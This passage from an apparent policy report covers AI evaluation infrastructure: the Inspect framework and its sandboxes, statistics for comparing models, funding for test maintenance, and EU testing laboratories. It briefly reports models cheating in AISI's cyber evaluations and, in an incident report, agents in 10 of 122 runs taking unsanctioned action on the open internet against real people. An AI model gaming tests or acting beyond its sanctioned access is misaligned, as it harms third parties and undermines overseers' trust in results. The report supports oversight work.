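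4. The test sandbox is the isolated environment in which those actions happen. Inspect itself stays outside and passes in the commands that the model requests. If the model's program deletes every file it can reach, the authority loses only copies.
5. The scorer compares the two decisions. If the model has to end its answer with "shortlist" or "reject", a simple comparison of text is enough. Longer answers may need a judge model, which can make the kinds of mistakes that the Network found.
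6. The log keeps the prompts, replies, tool calls and scores, so that an official can later open any pair and read what the model did.

The official starts the test with a single command that names the model. Changing the name runs the same test on another company's model. The documentation's own example, which tests whether a model can follow what the characters in a short story believe, takes only about 20 lines of code because Inspect supplies every step and the scorer. The hiring test would take more:

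| Part | What the authority can reuse unchanged | What it must write or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The format, and any ready-made test that fits | Realistic applications in its own language |
| Solver | Steps that prompt a model and collect its answers | The step that keeps the two applications apart |
| Tools | Running code, editing text, browsing the web | Anything specific to the vendor's product |
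| Test sandbox | Three ready-made types | Which type to use, and what the model can reach from it |
| Scorer | Text comparison and judge models | What counts as a fault, and how many faults justify action |
| Connection | Links to the main model companies and to open-weight models | A link to the vendor's finished program |
| Log | Recording and a viewer | Reading and interpretation |

The work in the middle column is mostly general programming, while the work in the right-hand column requires someone who knows the law, the language and the product. Inspect therefore helps an authority that lacks programmers more than one that has nobody who understands hiring.

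AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three types of test sandbox. The simplest uses containers, which keep programs apart but share one operating system. A second plugin starts and stops containers automatically as the workload changes, and can imitate more complicated computer systems. A third, for the riskiest tests, runs virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer.

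AISI also published a protocol for choosing between sandboxes based on which tools the model may use, how hard it would be for the model to break out into the host computer, and which networks it can reach. A container without internet access should be enough for the hiring test, but not for a test of whether a model can attack other computers. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

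### Who uses it

AISI dates its announcement of Inspect to 21 April 2024, but elsewhere gives May as the month of release. Allaire, who created Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that over 50 contributors had added to the program by November 2024. They included other government institutes, safety research organisations and AI companies. Allaire later founded Meridian Labs, which also builds evaluation software.

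The same announcement introduced Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that AISI set up with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Allaire wrote that organisations had each been building their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the results without outside review. The collection had dozens of tests at first. AISI reported that by June 2026 the collection had more than 200 tests and Inspect had more than 240 contributors.

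AISI's *inspect-ai* (2026), Inspect's entry in a software catalogue, lists about two new versions a week from April 2024 to 26 September 2026. The entry still classes Inspect as a beta, or unfinished product. Frequent releases get fixes to users quickly, but an authority that wants to repeat a test exactly must record which version it used and keep track of the 41 other software packages that Inspect needs.

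Government institutes have adopted at least parts of the software. By August 2025 AISI had helped CAISI and two research organisations that test advanced models, Apollo Research and METR, to use its test sandboxes. In June 2026 AISI reported that other government institutions, which it did not name, were using both Inspect and the sandboxes. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires Inspect for any evaluation submitted to AISI's collection of tests for autonomous systems.

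Apollo Research's switch to Inspect is the best evidence that the framework saves work. Apollo already had its own framework but dropped it after trying Inspect for three months. It explained that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", namely tools for studying a model's inner workings and secure sandboxes for testing agents. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR built an open-source platform on top of Inspect to run large evaluations on rented computers, and it also contributes code to Inspect.

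These decisions support the argument about fixed costs, but Apollo and METR employ specialists in writing evaluations, and a market surveillance authority with two engineers may find the same software much harder to use. The number of contributors is even weaker evidence, because a person who corrected a spelling mistake counts the same as one who designed a sandbox. All these figures also come from AISI, which has an interest in its software looking successful.

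None of the figures measure how many faults overseers found with Inspect that they would otherwise have missed, or how many decisions changed as a result. AI companies can also download Inspect, so it may speed up their testing as much as the overseers'.

### Moonshot and Dioptra

Singapore and the US have their own public testing software. Singapore released Project Moonshot in 2024 for both companies and government testers. It combines ready-made tests with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad answers. Singapore used it for the Network's joint government exercise in ten languages.

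NIST designed Dioptra for a narrower purpose: measuring how much worse a machine-learning model performs under deliberate attack, such as when someone alters an image slightly or plants false examples in the training data. NIST published a new version in July 2024. Dioptra would suit an authority testing whether such attacks could fool a face-recognition system, but not one that wanted to watch an agent carry out a long task. Although CAISI is part of NIST, it adopted AISI's sandboxes for its agent tests, which suggests that Dioptra did not meet that need.

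The three programs overlap little enough that an overseer might reasonably use more than one. Where they overlap, running the same test on two of them can reveal faults in either.

### Copying a published test

An authority that uses a test from Inspect Evals depends on someone else having copied it correctly from the original research. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how difficult this is, based on eight months of maintaining the collection. Volunteers do much of the copying, working for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers under one manager. Each volunteer writes a plan for the manager to review before coding, and pairs of volunteers check each other's work on part of the data. Reviewers also read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks, since a broken tool would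 make every model look worse than it is.

The main check is to run a leading model on the copy and compare its score with the published one. If the scores differ by more than 5%, someone has to find out why. Abbas and colleagues report that such differences are fairly common, because researchers often do not publish the exact settings they used, such as the temperature or model version. Some papers also leave out parts of the method, and some of the original code contains faults. A volunteer who corrects a fault in the original may therefore fail a check that they would have passed by copying the fault.

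Contributors are supposed to run the whole test when they can afford to, but they often run only a random part of it, with a limit of $100 or 10% to 20% of the data. Suppose a model answered 70% of 500 questions correctly in the original study, and a volunteer runs a perfect copy of the test on 50 of them. By chance alone, the new score will differ from 70% by more than 5 percentage points about four times in ten. If the copy has a fault that lowers scores by 8 points, the new score will still fall within 5 points of 70% about three times in ten. A check this small can catch a badly broken test, but an authority that wants to base a decision on the score should run all the questions itself.

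Contributors also have to repeat the manual checks whenever an evaluation changes. Checking 200 evaluations once at $100 each would cost $20,000, not counting anyone's time. Tests of agents often have only a few, very different tasks, and a model may fail all of them. A score of zero could mean that the model is weak or that a tool is broken, so contributors have to read the logs to find out which.

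Because models' answers vary, evaluators also need to know how many times to ask each question. Abbas and colleagues ask 100 random questions ten times each, then calculate how much the marks vary, on average, between attempts at the same question and how much the average marks vary from question to question. Repeating questions is worthwhile until the variation between attempts, divided by the number of attempts, is much smaller than the variation between questions.

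Suppose the variance between attempts is 0.10 and the variance between questions is 0.12. On a test of 100 questions, the score's standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is about 4.7 percentage points with one attempt per question. It falls to 3.7 with five attempts and 3.6 with ten. Going from five attempts to ten therefore doubles the cost but reduces the standard error by only about 0.1 percentage points, which agrees with what the Network found in its hacking tests.

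Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure, and the small checks make this common-mode failure more likely. They also worry that standard tests might discourage people from inventing better ones.

Abbas and colleagues want a trusted arrangement for keeping some questions private, because companies can train their models on public ones. They also propose a shared database of reliable results so that organisations need not pay for the same run twice. Reproducibility was still an unresolved problem in September 2026, when *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) described joint work on it by AISI and the EvalEval Coalition.

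### Comparing two models

A common method matters most when an overseer wants to compare models. Suppose an authority gives two models the same 200 questions on employment law, with these results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 116 | 24 |
| **Model A wrong** | 8 | 52 |

Model A answers 140 questions correctly (70%) and Model B 124 (62%), a difference of 8 percentage points. If the authority knows only these totals, it has to treat the scores as independent and combine their standard errors, which are 3.24 points for A and 3.43 for B:

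SE(unpaired) = √(3.24² + 3.43²) = 4.72 points

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from −1.3 to 17.3 points, so the authority can't rule out that the models are equally good.

Abbas and colleagues recommend a paired analysis, which uses the difference on each question. The difference is 1 on the 24 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 8 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 168. The average is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.39, which gives:

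SE(paired) = 0.39 / √200 = 0.028, or 2.8 points

The interval now runs from 2.6 to 13.4 points, and the authority can conclude that A did better on this test. The paired interval is narrower because a hard question tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect.

This works only if both models answered the same questions and someone kept the score for each answer. If one authority tests Model A, another tests Model B, and both publish only their totals, nobody can do the calculation afterwards. Sharing Inspect logs would solve the problem of the missing scores.

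It would not correct a difference in method. Suppose the authority that tested Model B had set a limit that cut off long answers, so its software marked 16 correct answers as wrong. Without the limit, B would also have scored 140. The paired analysis uses only the marks, so it would still give an interval of 2.6 to 13.4 points, and the authorities would confidently report a difference that their own settings had created. The error in Singapore's first mathematics score was nearly as large as the one in this example.

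Running both models on the same version of one framework, with the same settings, makes such an error less likely. Some risk remains, because a length limit would still penalise whichever model writes longer answers. Prompts pose a similar problem, since the best prompt for one model may work poorly for another. For consistency, Abbas and colleagues chose not to adjust the prompts in Inspect Evals for each model, and they accept that this may favour some models.

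### What free software leaves to pay for

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the facilities that it has built around Inspect over two years. AISI wrote that most of this work is "invisible, rarely documented", and that every team starts it from scratch. The guide divides the facilities into five layers:

- **Evaluate** is Inspect itself, which runs and scores the tests.
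- **Isolate** covers the test sandboxes, with stronger isolation for riskier work.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets the institute audit those calls and control spending.
- **Run** is the platform that researchers work on, including their machines, data and computing power.
- **Scale** provides enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

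The small authority could run its hiring test with the first two layers and an ordinary account with a model company, but an institute that tests the most capable models needs most of the other layers. UK AISI says it hopes organisations will use the guide to build their own version of AISI, and that it showed the guide to the Network's other members in Seoul in July 2026. The guide links to open-source code where it exists. Otherwise it gives only a description, which is of limited value to an authority that lacks the equipment described, such as a supercomputer.

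Even with every layer in place, free software doesn't reduce the cost of running a model or the time needed to read the logs. Suppose an institute gives a model 50 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each. It allows 30 million tokens per attempt, the smallest budget with which any model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the 500 attempts would cost up to $15,000. If a specialist spent half an hour on each log, reading them all would take 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Testing ten models a year would cost up to $150,000 and occupy more than one full-time specialist.

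The institute could save money by setting a lower limit on tokens, but it might then underestimate what the model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Skipping the logs is also risky, because a high score does not necessarily mean that a model solved the tasks as intended. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

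AISI has released free tools to reduce both the computing power and the reading time that tests require. One, optstop, stops testing a question once the estimate is precise or stable enough, and moves the computing power to questions that are still uncertain. Another turns the log of an agent's work into an interactive report. AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that models can help sort and interpret these logs, but their judgements can be wrong and reviewers need to check them against the original passages. The tools should shorten the seven weeks of reading, though they still require a reader who understands hacking.

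### The cost of a safe facility

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs of one cyber test had taken unsanctioned action on the open internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI stopped the test within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

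AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it. The agents had not broken out of their test sandbox. AISI did not monitor the test as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the problem only after agents had acted. The sandbox software worked as intended, but the test lacked the expensive parts of a safe facility: detailed control over what an agent can reach, and a way to notice a problem and stop the agent immediately.

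AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. Several of its teams worked on these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October, although some of the security work remained.

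AISI needed about two months even though it wrote the sandbox software itself. An authority with two engineers could download the same software in minutes, but it would have nobody to build the monitoring or respond to an alarm at night. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five full-time employees. Ten authorities that each ran dangerous tests would need about 50 people for this alone, while one shared laboratory would need about five. The hiring test requires none of these precautions, so the small authority could run it on an ordinary computer and leave hacking tests to a laboratory equipped to run them safely.

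## Who pays to maintain shared oversight software

Inspect is free to download, but someone has to maintain it indefinitely. An overseer that adopts a shared tool depends on its maintainers and on whoever pays them. Short contracts and small grants have partly funded Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests. In May 2026 its maintainers stopped accepting the code of new tests because they could no longer maintain it all.

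### What maintainers do

Suppose the small authority publishes its hiring test, and an authority in another country sends in a Portuguese version. Somebody has to read the new code and confirm that it scores answers the same way. If the test counts "not shortlisted" as "shortlisted", somebody has to find the fault and fix it. Somebody also has to answer officials who write in because they can't get the test to run.

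Maintainers also have to follow changes in other people's software, because a test can break even if its own code stays the same. Arcadia Impact, which managed Inspect Evals at the time, reported that some evaluations in the collection stopped working entirely when a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0. Other changes altered a test's behaviour without anyone noticing, which is worse than a crash because the user gets no warning.

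Maintenance work grows as a project succeeds, because maintainers have more questions to answer, more contributions to review and more tests to fix when they break. The collection grew from more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 to more than 120 by May 2026. AISI's figure of over 200 probably counts separate tasks, since one evaluation can contain several. If each evaluation needed five hours of upkeep a year, the annual total would have risen from 350 hours to 600.

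Grants more often pay for new work than for maintenance. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), from Founders Pledge, lists three grants for evaluation work: $500,000 and $200,000 for evaluations of manipulation for the EU AI Office, and $63,000 for a public dashboard of results. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has invited proposals for new tests of AI agents. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that in the early months of Inspect Evals, AISI paid for development and maintenance, while Open Philanthropy paid to coordinate the volunteers who added tests. Overseers need new tests once models can pass the old ones, but each test needs upkeep after its grant ends, and funders have little to show for upkeep that only keeps a test working.

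Work on shared oversight software can be precarious. Duong, an engineer, planned to spend two months improving Inspect and related software but stayed for seven, and maintainers accepted 56 of Duong's changes. Two grants of $10,000 covered about a fifth of what Duong estimated an industry job would have paid. Duong worked unpaid for the last five months while looking for long-term funding.

### The request of autumn 2025

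AISI had paid Arcadia Impact to manage Inspect Evals since January 2025. When the contract came up for renewal, Arcadia asked to double its staff from 1.5 to 3.0 full-time equivalents. AISI's budget was tight and the new contract had to include 20% VAT, so the staff shrank instead. Arcadia then sought $50,000 from donors on Manifund, a website for funding projects, to cover the gap from September to November.

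| | Wanted | Expected without the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.0 FTE | 1.2 FTE |
| Engineering time | At least 68 hours | Less than 45 hours |
| Budget for three months | £90,000 | £53,000 |

Arcadia didn't say what period the hours cover, but they are probably weekly, since 1.2 FTE at 37.5 hours a week is 45 hours. It estimated from past records that 68 hours would let it meet its target response times in over 80% of cases. The targets were three days for a first reply to a proposed change or a fault report, and 24 hours for later replies on a change. The estimate left no room for growth, or for urgent requests from major users that needed an answer within about a day.

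At 37.5 hours a week, 68 hours is about 1.8 FTE. The rest of the 3.0 FTE would have gone to management, urgent work and improvements. Basic upkeep was therefore short by about a third, less than the gap between 3.0 and 1.2 suggests. The estimate comes from a funding applicant that proposed the response times and calculated the hours itself. The application says users found slow replies a significant problem, but it also includes praise from a contributor whose changes were usually reviewed within 24 hours. Both may be true, since contributors who had a bad experience were less likely to write a testimonial.

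At £90,000 a quarter, the full team would cost £360,000 a year, less than 1% of AISI's budget. AISI could have afforded this, but maintenance had to compete with testing new models, which is more urgent and easier for ministers to notice.

Arcadia raised the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget that Manifund's donors had entrusted to him, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 in the same way. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

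### Checks that every user repeats

In September 2025 Arcadia asked users what was wrong with the collection, and six people at AISI and two at CAISI replied in detail. They did not fully trust the tests, so they rechecked them before use, which Arcadia said "wastes time and duplicates effort". Some tests crashed, and in others a badly configured tool or a model that cheated could distort the score without warning. Users also wanted to change how a test scored answers without rewriting its code.

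Allaire had presented Inspect Evals as a remedy for duplicated work, but these complaints show that it removed only some of it. Suppose a test takes 80 hours to write and 20 to check. Ten overseers working separately would need 1,000 hours. If they shared one copy and trusted the original check, they would need 100. If each of them repeated the check, they would need 300. That is still 70% less than working separately, but two-thirds of those 300 hours would go to repeated checks.

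Some repeated checking is useful because a second person may catch a fault that would otherwise mislead everyone. But ten private checks are a poor way to get this benefit if nobody shares the results. A maintainer with another 20 hours could do a second check and publish it, and the ten users might then only need to read it.

Eight replies are too few to show how common the problem was, but they are better evidence than the staffing figures. They came from people at the two institutes that most needed the tests to work, one of which was paying for the tests.

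### A list instead of a collection

The donation covered three months but didn't solve the underlying problem. On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable". Authors now keep their tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them with a link to a fixed version. Each test installs separately, so an update to one can't break another.

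Most quality checks are no longer required for a test to be listed. According to Inspect Evals' guide for authors, automated checks confirm that the code is public and that the link leads to a fixed version. Anthropic's Claude then reviews new entries to see whether the code matches its description and whether it does anything dangerous, such as stealing passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude. None of these checks confirms that the test reproduces the original research's scores.

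This moves work from the maintainers to the users. AISI has engineers who can judge an unfamiliar test, but the small authority might assume a test is good because it is on the list. Inspect Evals plans to show how well each test meets its standards, which would help the authority if it knew how to read the results.

The maintainers have also limited who can change the older tests. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) announces that only contributors they have approved in advance may now submit code. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that show it. This may be partly because AI tools have made changes quick to write, while a person still has to review them. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use coding agents but requires a human to check the code before submitting it.

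It is less clear who pays for this work now. Jay Bailey, the project's head of technology, wrote in an undated comment that AISI had a contract with Arcadia and that a restructuring was under way, though its outcome was uncertain. By 23 November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit. The release notes of that date list AISI, Arcadia and the Vector Institute as contributors but don't list a current funder. An authority planning to rely on the collection for several years would have good reason to ask who funds it.

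### Meridian Labs and Petri

Inspect has also moved partly outside government. Its documentation credits the framework to UK AISI and Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that Allaire helped found. According to UK AISI's list of add-ons, AISI maintains several of the test sandboxes, while Meridian maintains tools for analysing logs and a sandbox, based on one of Duong's packages, that runs on rented computers.

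*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Meridian took over Petri in May 2026 from Anthropic, one of the firms that overseers examine. Petri uses one AI model, the auditor, to act out situations that might lead another model to deceive, flatter or help with something harmful. A third model then scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and says that AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

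Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people would see its results as neutral. This argument is reasonable, because a rival with a bad score could object that Anthropic controlled the test and might change it, and AISI would have to answer that objection before it could use the result. Rivals may also be more willing to contribute to a tool that a competitor doesn't own, and a nonprofit can maintain a tool after the company loses interest in it.

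However, a new owner does not change how Anthropic designed Petri. The company chose which kinds of bad behaviour to look for first, and any it overlooked may still be missing. It has also had many chances to correct the problems Petri found in Claude. Suppose Claude misbehaves in 2% of Petri's public scenarios and a rival model in 6%, but both misbehave in 7% of new scenarios that AISI has kept private. Claude's advantage on the public scenarios would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This could happen without anyone cheating, and AISI can check for it by writing its own scenarios, since Petri's code is open.

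Meridian's independence also depends on its funding and board members. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions lists Meridian's funding, board and decision rights in relation to Anthropic among the things to watch. If AI companies paid most of Meridian's costs, they would have some influence over which faults it fixed first, even if they didn't ask for it. Meridian now maintains Petri and much of the software around Inspect, so a funding shortfall would affect several tools at once.

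### Two warnings from computer security

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts a large share of the world's internet traffic. In late 2011 a volunteer submitted a new feature that contained a fault, and the one person who reviewed the code missed the fault. The feature went out to users in March 2012. Researchers announced the fault, which they named Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014. For two years it had let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of affected servers.

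At that point OpenSSL had one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who managed its finances. It also earned money from contracts, but these mostly paid for work that particular customers wanted. Within three weeks the Linux Foundation had persuaded companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook to pledge $3.9 million over three years for essential open-source projects. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. But some users had lost patience by then, and part of the duplication returned when the developers of the OpenBSD operating system started their own version of OpenSSL that April and Google announced another in June.

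The CVE list gives every publicly known software weakness a number, so that a vendor and a hospital's security staff can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list with money from the US government. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and the service did not stop. Members of the list's board announced a separate foundation to reduce the list's dependence on one government, and the EU opened its own database of weaknesses in May.

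OpenSSL had many users but almost no regular funding for maintenance, while the CVE list had enough funding but only one important source. Inspect Evals had both weaknesses in autumn 2025. Faults in AI tests are also harder to notice than stolen passwords, because nobody has an immediate reason to complain when a model wrongly passes.

### Ways to pay

Overseers and their supporters have several models to choose from:

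| Source | Sum | Duration | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI contract for Inspect Evals | £53,000 | Three months | Work agreed with one institute |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund | Over €23.5 million in two years | Depends on the federal budget | Open technologies in the public interest |
| ROOST | Over $27 million | First four years | Open tools for online safety, especially for children |
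| Current AI | $400 million at first, with a target of $2.5 billion | Five years | AI in the public interest, including data and open tools |
| Open Source Endowment | Over $750,000 invested | Meant to be permanent | Nonprofit projects only, paid from investment returns |

Germany's model comes closest to regular public funding of maintenance. *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, by Groh and Krakenbürger, reports that the fund supported over 60 technologies in its first two years. The fund now belongs to a Sovereign Tech Agency that also has a fellowship for maintainers. Average funding is a little under €400,000 per technology, roughly what the full Inspect Evals team would cost for a year. However, heise online's *More than funding* reports 500 applications worth €114 million, nearly five times the money available. A tool with a few dozen institutional users might struggle to compete for funding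 with software that runs on millions of computers.

Campaigners want the EU to copy the German fund. A study described in Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) lists maintenance among the proposed fund's five tasks. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, helped pay for the study. OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) made the case to the Commission's president in May. The signatories include maintainers and companies that would benefit.

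ROOST and Current AI both began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with money from technology companies and foundations. Current AI also received money from the French government. Both have far more to spend than was ever requested for Inspect Evals. But ROOST mainly serves online platforms that need to find abusive material, and Current AI has to divide its money among many purposes, so neither is an obvious home for a regulator's test software. Companies also give directly, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others for open-source security. Such funding is better suited to shared security work than to a tool for judging the donors' own models.

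The Open Source Endowment promises the longest support but so far has the least money to give. It plans to spend 5% of its assets a year, according to *Silicon Valley's Open Wallet for Open Source* (2026). With $750,000 in assets, it could spend $37,500 a year, which is less than Inspect Evals sought for three months. FOSS Force (2026) calculated that even a 10% return would yield about $75,200, and that a fall in the markets could leave nothing to distribute. An endowment would need almost $10 million to pay for the full Inspect Evals team indefinitely. The Endowment hopes to reach $100 million within seven years, which would give it $5 million a year for all the projects it supports.

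The overseers that use a tool could also pay for it. Ten of them could fund the full Inspect Evals team for £36,000 a year each. At the team's average hourly cost, £36,000 would buy about 500 hours of work, or 25 of the 20-hour checks in the earlier example. An institute that would otherwise repeat more than 25 checks a year would save money by contributing. The small authority with its one hiring test would not, so it makes sense for the largest users to pay most and let the others use the tool free. If their contracts ran for three years and ended at different times, one government's budget cut would cost the maintainers only part of their income.

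## Pooled AI testing facilities in European law and budgets

Overseers who pay to maintain shared software may still have nobody to run it. Article 84 of the AI Act also provides for a laboratory for them. So far the EU has budgeted €1.5 million for a pilot of this laboratory, while the EU and its member states have together put over €220 million into facilities where developers test their own products.

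### The tasks in Article 84

Article 84 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The official name for the laboratories that the Commission must designate is "Union AI testing support structures". The article is only two sentences long because it takes most of their tasks from Article 21(6) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance. That law provides for Union testing facilities, which are laboratories that the Commission designates to test products for the authorities of all member states. EU Grants' *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), a call for funding proposals, lists the main tasks of the AI structures:

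- testing AI products when a market surveillance authority, the AI Office or the Commission asks
- giving technical and scientific advice
- developing new techniques for analysing AI systems
- ensuring that tests of AI products are reliable

The structures would work only for public bodies. Vendors could not pay them to check products before launch, so the structures would never have to judge a client's work.

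### One request from start to finish

Suppose the small authority wants a structure to test the hiring program in 2028. Existing law covers some of the steps and leaves others open:

| Step | What the law settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the Act covers the program | High-risk duties for hiring systems start on 2 December 2027; systems already on sale are exempt until their design changes significantly | Whether a series of small updates amounts to a significant change |
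| Check who supervises the vendor | The national authority, if the vendor built on another company's model | Little |
| Ask for a test | Any market surveillance authority may ask | Article 84 sets no deadline, fee or order of priority |
| Get access | The authority can demand documents and data | How the structure would share that access and protect trade secrets |
| Run the test | The structure can develop its own techniques | Which technical standard defines a pass |
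| Act on the result | The authority decides | Whether the method would survive a challenge from the vendor |

The exemption in the first row could rule out the request. The original AI Act exempted systems on sale before 2 August 2026, and the European Union's Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. If the vendor first sold the program in 2026 and has made only minor changes since, the high-risk duties do not apply to it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The small authority would therefore need to find out when the program was first sold and how it has changed since before looking for a laboratory.

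The lack of an order of priority would matter as soon as requests exceeded the structure's capacity. Suppose it has ten engineers and each test takes three staff-months, so it can finish 40 tests a year. If each of the 27 countries sends two requests a year, the backlog grows by 14 tests annually, not counting any requests from the AI Office. The structure would have to decide whether to take requests in order of arrival, give each country a quota, or start with the most dangerous products. A small country would probably do best under a quota, but the public might be safer if the riskiest products came first.

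Technical standards are meant to specify how vendors can meet the Act's requirements, and legislators cited delays to these standards as one reason for the Omnibus. Without a standard, the laboratory can report that the program rejects women in 6% of the cases in which it accepts an otherwise identical man, but someone else has to decide whether that rate breaks the law.

### Laboratories for textiles and ecodesign

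The European Commission already designates laboratories for ordinary products, following the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1267* (2022). It consults a network of national authorities about which products need a laboratory, then either invites public laboratories in the member states to apply or appoints one of its own. It reviews each designation regularly and can withdraw it if the laboratory no longer meets the conditions.

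The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1456* (2024) designated an Austrian institute for ecodesign and energy labelling, the rules on how much energy products use and how their labels show it. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/526* (2025) designated a Lithuanian regulator for electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether devices interfere with one another. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1481* (2026) designated a Greek laboratory for textiles.

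| Products | Who runs the laboratory | Designated | Next review due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecodesign and energy labelling | HBLFA Francisco Josephinum, a public teaching and research institute | 27 May 2024 | June 2029 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Communications Regulatory Authority of Lithuania | 21 March 2025 | April 2030 |
| Textiles | General Chemical State Laboratory, part of Greece's public revenue authority | 2 July 2026 | July 2031 |

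Market surveillance authorities, their EU network, the Commission and other government or intergovernmental bodies may use these laboratories. All three laboratories belong to existing public institutions. Designation opens a laboratory to other countries but does not by itself add staff. It works best where one country has equipment that others lack. If every country is short of people who can test AI, there may be no suitable laboratory to designate.

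Testing facilities for ordinary products may have had a similar problem. The calls that led to the Austrian and Lithuanian designations each also sought a laboratory for construction products. The Commission may have wanted two, or nobody suitable may have applied the first time.

The decisions do not give the calls' opening dates, so the exact time each designation took is unclear. The ecodesign call cannot have opened before the procedure took effect in August 2022, so that designation took less than two years. The textiles call has a reference number dated 2025–2026, which suggests that designation took at most 18 months.

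Setting up testing facilities after the law passed took longer. Legislators passed the market surveillance regulation in June 2019, and the Commission adopted the designation procedure three years later. Facilities for radio equipment and toys followed in April 2023, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/733* (2023). An AI structure that took as long from the AI Act's adoption in June 2024 would arrive in spring 2028, a few months after the duties for hiring systems begin. It could come sooner because the Commission already has a procedure to copy.

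None of the three calls for the laboratories in the table included AI. The Commission could still have designated an AI structure, because it can appoint its own laboratories without a call. Article 84 also adopts only the tasks of Union testing facilities and does not mention their designation procedure, so the Commission might use a different procedure for AI.

### The €1.5 million pilot

The Commission invited bids for a pilot on 29 February 2024, before the AI Act had become law, and closed the call three months later. It offered to pay all the costs and planned to sign the agreement in February 2025. The winner had to work out how to test AI systems against the Act's requirements and what staff and equipment a permanent structure would need. It also had to:

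- try out its approach on some AI systems
- advise the Commission and national authorities on request
- hold workshops where authorities could exchange information
- train their staff
- contribute to technical standards

The pilot was meant to produce a tested set of procedures and tools, training material for market surveillance authorities, and recommendations for permanent structures. The call record, the European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024), lists the competition as closed and refers readers to a separate notice of the evaluation results. It does not name a winner or include any finished procedures, training material or recommendations, so an official could not tell from it whether the pilot's tests exist or whom to ask for them.

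If one staff member costs €100,000 per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, €1.5 million would pay for 15 staff-years. That could produce a training course, a few tested methods and a sensible plan. It could not fund a laboratory for 27 countries for long, but the Commission did not require the pilot to include one.

The same call offered €2 million to support regulatory sandboxes and €6 million for an "innovation accelerator", which would produce guidance, software and training to help companies and public bodies comply with the Act. The pilot therefore accounted for 16% of the €9.5 million. The difference in scale was larger than this suggests, because the EU would pay only half the accelerator's costs and other funders would pay the rest. Some of the accelerator's work could also help overseers, since it included ways to measure accuracy and robustness, and the Commission wanted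 the final tools to be public.

### Facilities for developers

The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes four projects where companies can test AI products in realistic conditions, one each for farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. A company might test a robotic tractor on a farm or software for medical images in a clinic. Each project has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the total is over €220 million.

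According to the European Commission, some services started in July 2023, and all four facilities were due to open fully in January 2024. Small health companies could get tests free or at a reduced price, according to the facilities' own press release, *European Testing and Experimentation Facilities xTEF are open for business* (Ritzau).

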